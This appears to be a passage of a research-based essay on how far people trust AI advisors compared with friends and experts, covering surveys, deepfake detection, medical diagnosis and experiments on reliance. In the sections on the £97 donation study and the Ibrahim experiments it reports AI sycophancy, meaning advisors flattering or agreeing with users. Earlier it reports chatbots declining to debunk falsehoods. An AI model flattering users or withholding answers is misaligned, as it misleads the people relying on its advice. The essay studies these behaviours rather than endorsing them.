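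The information an assistant finds and passes on depends on the language and the subject. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten pro-China falsehoods. The tools repeated them 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin. In a later audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53% of the time, mostly by declining to answer. This figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because a refusal is less harmful than a falsehood. Morgan Wack, a researcher who spoke to NPR, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. This could easily be the case for a rumour about a small-town councillor.

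Assistants do better on everyday civic questions, though they have trouble with details. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on the sensitive topics. But some answers gave outdated rules as current, or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

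Users can follow an assistant's citations back to the original speaker, but the cited sources don't always support the assistant's claims. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited sources. For answers that cite YouTube videos, *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three AI models to judge whether the video supported the claim. Two judged about 4% to 6.5% of claims unsupported, depending on the subject, while the third, GPT-5.2, judged 12% to 19% unsupported, mostly because it counted overstatements. Unsupported claims often included a precise date or name that the video never mentioned, and a reader would probably take that kind of detail as a sign of care.

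### Judging whether an image is genuine

When the resident asks about the clip itself, the assistant has to act as an expert on forgery. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested this skill in *Can You Trust What You See?*, using the kinds of photographs people submit in small legal disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and spoiled food. They collected 200 real photographs and had six image generators each make a counterpart to every one, producing 1,200 fakes. Then 136 members of the public and four general-purpose AI models judged which images were real.

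People were right 64.8% of the time overall and did no better than chance on the two best generators. The AI models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they spotted only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator, Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

A verdict of "genuine" from such a model is almost no evidence that an image is real if the forger is good. The model gives that verdict for 100% of real images and 94.1% of these fakes, so the likelihood ratio is 1.00 / 0.941, or about 1.06. The resident in the invented case got this verdict, which, added to the devalued video, would raise the probability of the rumour from 18% to 19%. A verdict of "fake" is much stronger evidence. The model raised no false alarms in 200 real photographs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 1.5%, and even on the hardest fakes the likelihood ratio in favour of forgery is probably at least 0.059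 / 0.015, or about 4.

These were still photographs, and video might be easier or harder. The results for faces are much better. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), GPT-5.2 detected 84.3% of the faces made by one of OpenAI's own image generators and 87.9% of those made by another company's. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) adds in its subtitle that the models have not caught up in calibration, so their confidence is a poorer guide than young adults' to whether they are right. Evidently, a model that is good at detecting fake portraits isn't necessarily good at detecting fake photographs of dented cars, and a new image generator can make it fail at either.

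Asking a second chatbot is probably a weak precaution. Tan and colleagues found that the four models tended to make the same mistakes, while people's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models'. A careful look by a person therefore adds more than another assistant's opinion, even though people are not especially good at the task. It may be better to have the assistant look for the clip's origin. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this approach, in which systems use web search to detect misleading videos. The assistant then becomes a go-between again, and its answer is limited by what others have published about the clip.

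### Diagnosing difficult cases

AI systems have a much stronger record as experts in medicine. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study of a system called MAI-DxO in *Science*, and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. Inside MAI-DxO, several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the likely value of each test against its cost.

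On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. An earlier version of the research, from 2025, compared the system with 21 physicians who scored 20%. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that those physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The published study partly addresses this objection. Physicians scored 22% without references, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, so textbooks and web searches raised their score by 14 points but left it 47 points below MAI-DxO's.

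The same report cites a criticism by the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams, not lone generalists, normally handle cases this hard. The study therefore does not show that the system beats the doctors a patient with a rare disease would eventually see. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study also did not establish patient outcomes, and a hospital study is to follow. Some evidence does go beyond simulations. In a separate study in Science, described in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's older o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of tasks that included real emergency cases.

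An expert also depends on witnesses. In the journal's cases, doctors had already examined a patient and recorded what they found, and the system could get those findings on request. Someone typing symptoms into a phone at home has to notice the relevant ones and describe them accurately. The father with the children's medicine would also be consulting a general chatbot, and he can learn little about its accuracy from MAI-DxO's score.

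### Whether an expert's judgement should replace one's own

A patient who consults a system with a record like MAI-DxO's must decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives a strict answer for human authorities, known as preemptionism. She argues that when people recognise an authority on a subject, they should let the authority's judgement replace their own reasons for and against a claim, rather than add it to those reasons.

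The main argument for this view is about track records. Suppose the patient answers yes-or-no medical questions correctly 60% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the system will be right in six out of seven of those. If she always adopts its answer, she is right 90% of the time. If she keeps her own answer in a fifth of the disagreements, chosen at random, she is right only 84% of the time.

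Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks AI systems could in principle be authorities in their own right. He is tempted to extend this view to them, because a well-tested system does not get tired and can outperform any doctor in a narrow field. But he thinks the usual objections to preemptionism apply with more force to AI. Authorities sometimes overlook what a layperson knows, and a system's impressive record may lead users to assume it has already considered everything. People who depend on a bad authority can find it hard to notice that it is bad, and harder still with a machine, which doesn't hesitate or look unsure. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no reasons left with which to check it. This last worry applies more to an image classifier than to a chatbot, which will give reasons on request, though they may not reflect how it reached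 its answer.

Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which the system's answer is one weighty reason among others. In the example, which starts from even odds, the system's verdict shifts the odds by a factor of 9 and the patient's own opinion shifts them by a factor of 1.5. If the two agree, the odds in favour of their shared answer are 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. If they disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 in the system's favour, or about 86%. Either way she accepts the system's answer, as Zagzebski would advise, but she is more confident in it when her own opinion agrees. So the track-record argument counts against people who override a better source on a whim, but not against people who weigh their own opinion correctly.

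The two views give different advice when the patient has information the system lacks. Suppose she has been taking a relative's heart tablets, has not mentioned it, and this fact is 20 times less likely if the system's diagnosis is correct than if it is wrong. The odds that the diagnosis is correct fall from 9 to 0.45, a probability of 31%. It would be absurd for her to disregard the fact that she took the tablets because the system is usually right. A preemptionist could reply that she should tell the system about them and then defer to its new answer. Lange also recommends this as one option, and with a chatbot it takes a few seconds.

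In practice, Lange's rule is close to preemptionism with a list of exceptions. He says a user should defer to the system except in four situations, which call for withholding or revisiting deference: the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence the system may not have considered. Many preemptionists would accept some of these exceptions. The rule is also more practical than weighing everything, since few patients could put a ratio on their own opinion. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard, though some rigorously validated medical imaging tools come close.

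All of this assumes that a machine can be an authority. Rico Hauswald, whose work Lange builds on, thinks it can, because he takes being an authority to mean being better placed to supply reliable information. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues disagree in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so high accuracy alone does not oblige anyone to rely on these systems. But they think a person who has properly made a system part of her own work can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. A radiologist who knows when her software tends to fail would be a plausible example.

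Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects a popular argument for deferring to AI. The argument is that patients can follow a specialist's reasoning no better than a neural network's, so if blind trust in one "black box" is acceptable, blind trust in the other should be too. Boisseau denies that the two are alike in the way the argument requires. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

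For someone deciding whether to accept an answer, an advisor's tested reliability seems more important than what the advisor is called. *Of Opaque Oracles* makes this case with AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists rely on its predictions although nobody fully understands how it makes them, and the paper argues that this doesn't require the kind of trust they place in one another. In 2013 the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued that even a human expert's say-so is weak support for a claim, because studies had found expert opinion only slightly more accurate than chance and less accurate than formal decision procedures. That is too harsh on a pharmacist reading out a dose, but it is a good reason to ask any expert, human or machine, for evidence of accuracy. Understanding may still matter in cases unlike those tested, where a good record gives less assurance and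 someone has to notice that the case is unusual.

The resident's question is one of those cases. The photograph tests did not cover video, the models in them missed most of the best fakes, and the resident has a witness's account, which the assistant may not have considered. Under Lange's rule, the resident should not defer to the assistant's answer of "probably genuine". The assistant could still be a better source than the friend on whether the council was due to vote on the developer's plans, since the published minutes show this.

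## How far people already trust AI advisors compared with people they know

An assistant that can read the council's minutes may know more than the friend about the developer's plans, but the resident may still prefer to ask the friend. Pollsters have asked people how they feel about AI advisors, and researchers have run experiments to see whose advice people take. News reports often present the results as measures of "trust in AI", but the results cover at least five different things.

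A resident who only has an assistant tidy up emails is using AI. Showing it the clip and asking whether it is genuine is asking for advice, and telling it "I think my friend is lying to me" is confiding in it. The resident believes the assistant if they accept that the clip is genuine because it said so, and acts on its answer if they, say, vote against the councillor. People can do most of these things without the others. A patient can ask for a second opinion and not believe it, and someone might confide in a chatbot because its opinion doesn't matter to them. An AI advisor is part of someone's trusted circle only when they believe it on important matters without checking, and few surveys measure that.

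Chatbot use falls as the purpose becomes more personal. When Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in February 2026, 42% said they used chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. One in five adults under 30 used them for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over.

### Americans who use AI socially or emotionally

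According to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 27% of American adults who use the internet use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. In May 2026, pollsters asked 1,000 of these users whether they would rather talk with AI or with friends or family. Of those surveyed, 59% preferred friends or family, 27% valued both about equally, and 11% preferred AI.

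The 11% is a share of a share:

0.27 × 0.11 ≈ 0.03

About 3% of adult internet users say they would rather talk to an AI than to the people closest to them, and about 7% value both equally. The pollsters did not ask people who never use AI for anything personal, but few of them are likely to prefer talking to it.

Even the 27% is a generous count, because a single use in the past six months qualified and the listed uses included amusement. Two-thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves, and 38% had asked it for advice on personal matters such as relationships. Those who had asked for advice make up about 10% of adult internet users, in line with Pew's figure for emotional support or advice.

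In the group, 46% had "complete" or "a lot" of trust in the information and advice they got from AI, which is about 12% of all adult internet users. One in five said that their AI was at times more reliable than friends or family, but this is a weak claim, since it could be true of a dictionary too. While 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, only 31% had much trust that their chats were private, so at least 8% of the group had confided in AI without much trust in that privacy.

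*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, adapted the approach sociologists use to count human confidants. Users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, reported how many chatbots they felt "at ease with" and could talk to about private matters. The average was 2.89 on a scale where 1 meant no chatbots, 2 meant one, 3 meant two, and 4 meant three or four, so it falls just below the code for two chatbots. These users chose a site built for such conversations, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else. It does suggest that people who confide in chatbots may confide in more than one, as people do with friends.

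People who use AI for support do not necessarily approve of it. In June 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 39% of American adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group, 49% thought they did more to hurt and 23% thought they did more to help.

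### Asking about health

In a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). About eight in ten had asked a doctor or another health professional (The Star, *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice*, 2026), so most people who asked a chatbot had probably asked a professional as well.

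Kikuchi and colleagues found a similar figure, 34%, but they counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Four months earlier, only 20% told Pew they used chatbots "to get medical advice". Use may have grown a little between February and June, but most of the gap probably comes from the wording, since someone who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test might not call that medical advice.

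In the June survey, 28% of adults said they used chatbots to get health information quickly, 22% because chatbots are cheap or free, and 18% to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. Someone who can't afford a doctor may ask a chatbot without thinking it is as good as a doctor. Many people also use chatbots alongside a doctor, for instance to understand a diagnosis or lab results.

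Nearly all of these users found the information at least somewhat helpful, and 47% found it extremely or very helpful. Far fewer seem to think it is reliably correct. In a Pew survey from October 2025, 18% rated chatbots as extremely or very accurate on health, while nearly half called them very convenient, according to Healthcare Dive. For a rough comparison with other people, Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports that in the same survey, 85% of adults said they get health information at least sometimes from health care providers. Another 66% said the same of people with similar health issues, about three times the 22% who said it of AI chatbots.

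### Trust by topic in Britain and elsewhere

The most direct comparison of trust in AI and in friends comes from *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), which surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025. For two of six topics, each person rated how far they trusted information from AI chatbots, experts, friends and family, and three other sources. The table gives the percentages who trusted each source "somewhat" or "very much".

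| Topic | AI chatbots | Friends and family | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal relationships | 38 | 90 | 78 |
| Elections | 63 | 80 | 87 |
| Public services | 71 | 87 | 88 |
| Health | 67 | 80 | 97 |
| Legal matters | 69 | 76 | 97 |
| Climate change | 70 | 66 | 91 |

People trusted friends and family more than AI advisors on every topic except climate change, where the small gap might be due to chance. On the other topics, the gap ranged from 52 points on relationships to 7 on legal matters. People seem to favour friends most where friends have first-hand knowledge, which is sensible. But 80% also trusted friends and family on health, although most people's friends are not doctors.

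Trusting AI "somewhat" is a weak standard, and only 18% trusted it "very much" on health. The sample was also unusually keen on AI. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. The two questions cover different periods, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. This matters because weekly users' odds of trusting AI were three to four and a half times those of other people. A sample closer to the whole population would probably trust AI less, and might then trust friends more than AI on climate change too.

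Other surveys used vaguer questions. In a survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, more than three in five AI users described AI as a "life adviser" or a "confidant", according to Insurance Journal (2026). That figure combines seeking advice with confiding. Nielsen (2025), in *3 key findings from new report on generative AI use*, describes a six-country survey of trust in AI brands, which is different from believing a particular answer. More people trusted than distrusted ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, while the reverse was true for some other AI products.

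*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) reports a Spanish-language experiment that comes closer to the choice people face in life. Participants read 30 situations, from wanting to know when someone invented the light bulb to wanting revenge, and picked a guide for each: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The study's explanation, that people trust AI because they distrust other people, is plausible, since someone who expects people to gossip or judge has a reason to ask a machine. But "a peer" is a type of person, and a participant who distrusts peers in general may still have one friend whose word they trust.

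### Weight of advice

Survey answers show what people say about their advisors. To find out how much advice changes people's minds, psychologists ask for an estimate, show the advisor's estimate, and then let the person revise. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advisor's estimate that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advisor's estimate − first estimate)

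Suppose the resident first puts the chance that the councillor's clip is genuine at 30%. The assistant's estimate is 80%, and the resident moves to 50%. The weight on the assistant's estimate is (50 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.4. If the resident had heard only the friend's estimate of 10% and moved from 30% to 18%, the weight on that estimate would be (18 − 30) / (10 − 30) = 0.6. The resident gave the friend's estimate more weight, even though they moved 12 points after hearing it and 20 after hearing the assistant's.

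The weight is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they fully adopted it. The measure works badly when the advice is close to the person's first estimate. If the assistant had said 32% and the resident had moved to 34%, the weight would be 2, which doesn't meaningfully measure influence. If the assistant had said exactly 30%, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers usually drop such cases or limit the results to between 0 and 1.

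Averages can also hide the people who matter most for the trusted circle. An average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved two-fifths of the way toward the advisor's answer, or that two in five people accepted that answer completely while the rest ignored it.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts over 32 rounds with advice from different sources. When they had one advisor, they gave its advice an average weight of 0.41 if it was a personal AI and 0.44 if it was a human expert. With so few participants, a gap of 0.03 is no evidence that they preferred the expert. More notably, with either advisor they gave more than half the weight, on average, to their own first forecast.

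### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two psychological findings from before chatbots became common still shape the debate about how people respond to computer advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the human alternative. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in numerical estimates. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines appreciation as following the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

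Both findings can be true, since a person might prefer an algorithm at first and drop it after watching it fail. According to *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026), responses to AI also differ between objective and subjective tasks, and between favourable and unfavourable decisions. People also resist medical AI because they think it will overlook what is unique about them. Experts in a field tend to be more averse to AI than laypeople are.

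These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because chatbots, unlike algorithms that only produce a number, explain themselves and answer objections. Algorithm aversion in Dietvorst's sense also requires people to see the algorithm make a mistake, and someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister may never find out whether the advice was wrong.

Studies of chatbots give mixed results, though several favour AI. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared AI answers to questions about everyday well-being with the most popular answers on Reddit, a discussion site. They ranked the AI answers higher both overall and on warmth. GPT-4o, an older model, beat the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking at the expense of accuracy. People don't accept AI advice blindly, however. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch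 and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the badly justified advice.

### Advice on a £97 donation

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most direct comparisons so far. Its advisors could reply, whereas most earlier experiments had shown people a piece of written advice. The final sample of 572 people included those who served as human advisors.

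The other participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another participant, while a control group decided alone. The researchers truthfully told participants whether their advisor was an AI or a person, and gave both kinds of advisor similar instructions.

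People rated the AI advisors as much more trustworthy than the human ones, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.35 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference is 0.92 standard deviations (d = 0.92), so if the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI advisor scored higher than about 82% of the human ones. The AI advisors also came out ahead on how rational they seemed (d = 0.98), how convincing people found their advice (d = 0.91) and how good they thought it was (d = 0.89).

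The trustworthiness score averages ratings of four statements: that the advisor consistently gave its best answer, was honest, was competent, and was loyal to the participant's interests. People can rely on an advisor just because it is competent, but loyalty is closer to what Baier meant by trust. The average cannot show whether participants thought ChatGPT was loyal to them or mostly thought it was competent.

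The AI advisors wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors. The AI advisors were also more likely to give facts about the charity, say how they would split the money, and explain why. The human advisors were anonymous members of the public with no special knowledge of malaria charities and little reason to care how the chat went. Only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human, perhaps because some of the advisors seemed perfunctory. The main results were the same among those who did believe it.

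Participants also rated the AI advisors as more sycophantic than the human ones (d = 0.63). The advisor openly or implicitly endorsed what the person planned to do in 87% of the AI conversations, compared with 47% of the human ones. Both kinds of advisor rarely challenged the plan. Participants did not seem to think worse of an advisor for agreeing with them, and those who saw more agreement thought the advisor less manipulative.

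Yet people donated about the same amount whether they got advice from AI, from a person, or from no one. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The data were about five times as probable if AI and human advice had the same effect on donations as if their effects differed. The equivalent ratio for AI advice compared with no advice was only 2.4, so a small effect remains possible.

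This result is a reason not to treat trust ratings as forecasts of behaviour, but it does not show that people ignore advisors they trust. When advisors suggested an amount, the AI's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90, and advisors who recommend the same amount should lead to the same donations even if people trust one of them far more. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 trials, so in conversation it had moved a long way towards the person it was advising. The weight of advice also has little to measure when an advisor endorses the participant's plan, because the plan and the advice are already close. A better test of who has more influence would use advisors who disagree with the participant by the same amount.

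Other research suggests that people do act on AI advice. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), cited by Maier and colleagues, found that many people reported following a chatbot's personal advice. These were self-reports, whereas the lottery involved real money. The lottery also concerned generosity, on which most people already have an opinion. Advice about an unfamiliar contract or a rash might influence them more.

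Babin and Chauhan (2026) found almost the reverse in *Chatbot or humanaut?*. Maier and colleagues report that people in its economic games preferred human advice, which led them to behave more generously than AI advice did. They also point out that earlier experiments of this kind mostly used one-way advice. This may explain the disagreement, because one-way advice gives a chatbot no chance to answer questions, and Maier's participants asked the AI more questions about the charity than they asked the human advisors. The tasks also differed, so it is too early to say that people now generally prefer either source.

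### Choosing between AI advisors

People who decide to ask an AI must still choose which one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors. The first advisor recommended the option that best fitted the person's values and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

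In one dilemma, a person must choose between a promotion and more time with their children. The third advisor would tell someone who puts family first to take the promotion, because the extra money is a way of caring for the children. People chose this kind of advisor most often, 40% of the time, and chose each of the other two about 30% of the time. They may have wanted to hear a different conclusion from someone who cared about the same things.

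That seems to conflict with an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In it, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, all unlabelled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI. They said it understood them best, but didn't say its advice was more useful. The two results may be compatible, because Park's advisors disagreed with the option a questionnaire had picked out, which may not have been the one the participant favoured. Both experiments also suggest that people like an advisor that seems to understand them, whatever it recommends.

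Park and colleagues also described new tasks to participants and asked which advisor, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act on their behalf. Participants answered "none of them" 12% of the time for consulting and 38% of the time for acting. The tasks were hypothetical, but plenty of people evidently want an AI's opinion without letting it make the decision.

### Advice from one's own friends

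In most of these experiments, the human advisors are strangers, such as Reddit users or paid participants, who have no history with the person they advise and will never meet them again. Americans in the Marquette poll trusted their families far more than they trusted strangers. Maier's results therefore show that people rate a well-informed chatbot above an anonymous stranger with little to say, but they don't show that people would rate it above a family member.

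Ibrahim and colleagues studied something closer to real friendships. In one study, 228 people described a personal problem and then rated how important various kinds of support would be from either an AI or a particular person they would normally talk to. They wanted much more emotional support from the person (d = 0.77), and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). Their ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly between the person and the AI. If this holds more widely, friends' clearest advantage is comfort, and AI already competes with them as a source of information.

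In a longer study, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the AI was a modest 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but was slightly less satisfied with that time.

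Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a bigger change in how comfortable people say they are asking for advice. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Afterwards, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking people fell in two of the three groups and held steady in the third, whose chatbot drew on a survey they had filled in beforehand. Every group used AI, so the study can't show how much would have changed without it.

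In the British survey, by contrast, 90% trusted friends and family on relationships and 38% trusted AI. The samples differ, and the British respondents had not spent the previous five days talking to a chatbot about relationships. Comfort is also different from trust. Someone may find it easier to ask a chatbot about a failing marriage because their family won't hear about it, yet still think a friend would give a truer answer.

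None of these experiments had a participant's own friend or relative give the advice. Ibrahim's participants named a real confidant but only imagined the conversation. The experiments don't show whether the large advantage in Maier's trust ratings would shrink, vanish or reverse if the human advisor were someone the participant had known for ten years. A friend knows things about the person that no stranger does and has more to lose by giving careless advice. But friends may flatter too, and they may know nothing about the subject. People might also follow a friend's advice without believing it, because they will see the friend again and don't want to offend them.

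Researchers could test this by recruiting pairs of friends. Each participant would make a first estimate, see the friend's answer to some questions and an AI's answer to others, and then revise. If the questions had known answers and covered several subjects, the size of the revisions would show whose advice people follow on which subjects, and whether they are right to. Rounds in which the friend and the AI contradict each other would be the most useful, since the resident faces the same conflict.

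## Calibration, or matching trust to reliability

Calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a source and how reliable that source is on the kind of question at hand. An experiment on pairs of friends could show whether people follow a friend or an AI more often, but whether either habit is right depends on how often each source is right about the question. The resident would be well calibrated if they believed the assistant about the council's published minutes, which it can read, but gave little weight to its view that the clip is genuine, since such models can miss most of the best fakes. Someone who trusts the assistant "somewhat" on both is poorly calibrated, even though that moderate answer would look sensible in a survey.

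People also use "calibration" to describe the confidence a model states. A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for other percentages. This doesn't guarantee that a user's trust will match the model's reliability. A user could ignore perfectly calibrated confidence levels, and a user with enough experience of an overconfident model could learn to read its "99%" as 80%.

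### Switching and holding firm

The weight of advice measures how far people move towards an advisor, but not whether they should have moved. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures to fill this gap. People again answer before and after seeing the advice, because someone who ends up agreeing with a correct AI may have known the answer all along. Researchers then count only the questions on which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

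relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's right answer / times the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept their own right answer / times the person was right and the AI was wrong

People under-rely on an AI when they stick to a wrong answer even though the AI has the right one, and over-rely on it when they give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Someone who never takes the AI's advice scores a perfect 1 for self-reliance but 0 for AI reliance, so neither score is very informative alone.

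Suppose a woman disagrees with an assistant on 30 yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is right on 20 of them. She switches to its answer on 16 of those 20 and keeps her own answer on 3 of the 10 where she is right, so her scores are 0.8 and 0.3. She ends up with 19 right answers, compared with 10 if she had ignored the assistant and 20 if she had always followed it. She avoids three of its mistakes but rejects four of its right answers. She follows it 80% of the time when it is right and 70% when it is wrong, so she can hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

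Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either would alone, and the woman fails that test. The standard is demanding because, as they acknowledge, nobody can pick out an AI's errors if the errors follow no pattern. The best policy is then to follow whichever source is more accurate on average.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was right half the time. Participants who were initially wrong switched to the classifier's right answer 30% of the time, and those who were initially right kept their answer against its wrong advice 72% of the time. The researchers take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise bad advice. But participants still switched to wrong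 answers 28% of the time, almost as often as to right ones, so they may just have been reluctant to change their minds. When the classifier highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to right answers 39% of the time and to wrong ones 31% of the time, a modest sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

Other measures are also in use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, identifies three main approaches and finds little research on whether they are valid across different kinds of task.

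### Persuasion by advisors with good and bad records

People can match their reliance to an advisor's record only if they know that record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested how much this matters. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock into the pool (it falls). Participants got about half of the questions right.

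They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in a live text chat. In the first four chats, the advisor built up a record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each chat (ground-truth feedback). The table gives the percentage of participants who adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question.

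| Experiment | Advisor | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | AI | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| 3 | AI | No | 38 | not tested | 48 |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90 | 55 | not tested |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51 | 45 | not tested |

In Experiment 1, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, and received feedback. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. The assistant's record clearly affected their choices, but 61% still accepted its answer after watching it get the first four questions wrong. The researchers estimate that people this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. On a two-choice question, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the listener can pick the other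 answer. Most participants instead accepted the assistant's answer, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback, and the assistant's record no longer had an effect. The assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of people, and the one that had been right four times persuaded 90%.

These two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed. Experiment 3 therefore randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It was also a harder test of persuasion, because the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). With feedback, the assistant with the perfect record persuaded 67% of students, and the one with the worst record persuaded 21%.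 Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Matching reliance to an advisor's record also has a drawback, because a good record makes the advisor's next mistake more persuasive. These students had matched their reliance in this way, and 67% of them then gave up a right answer they had been nearly certain of.

Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint from the assistant, with no reasons and no chance to reply. With feedback, hints persuaded 25% of people if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people can learn from feedback whether to follow a hint that comes without reasons, much as they do with an advisor who talks. Conversation mainly made the assistant more persuasive overall.

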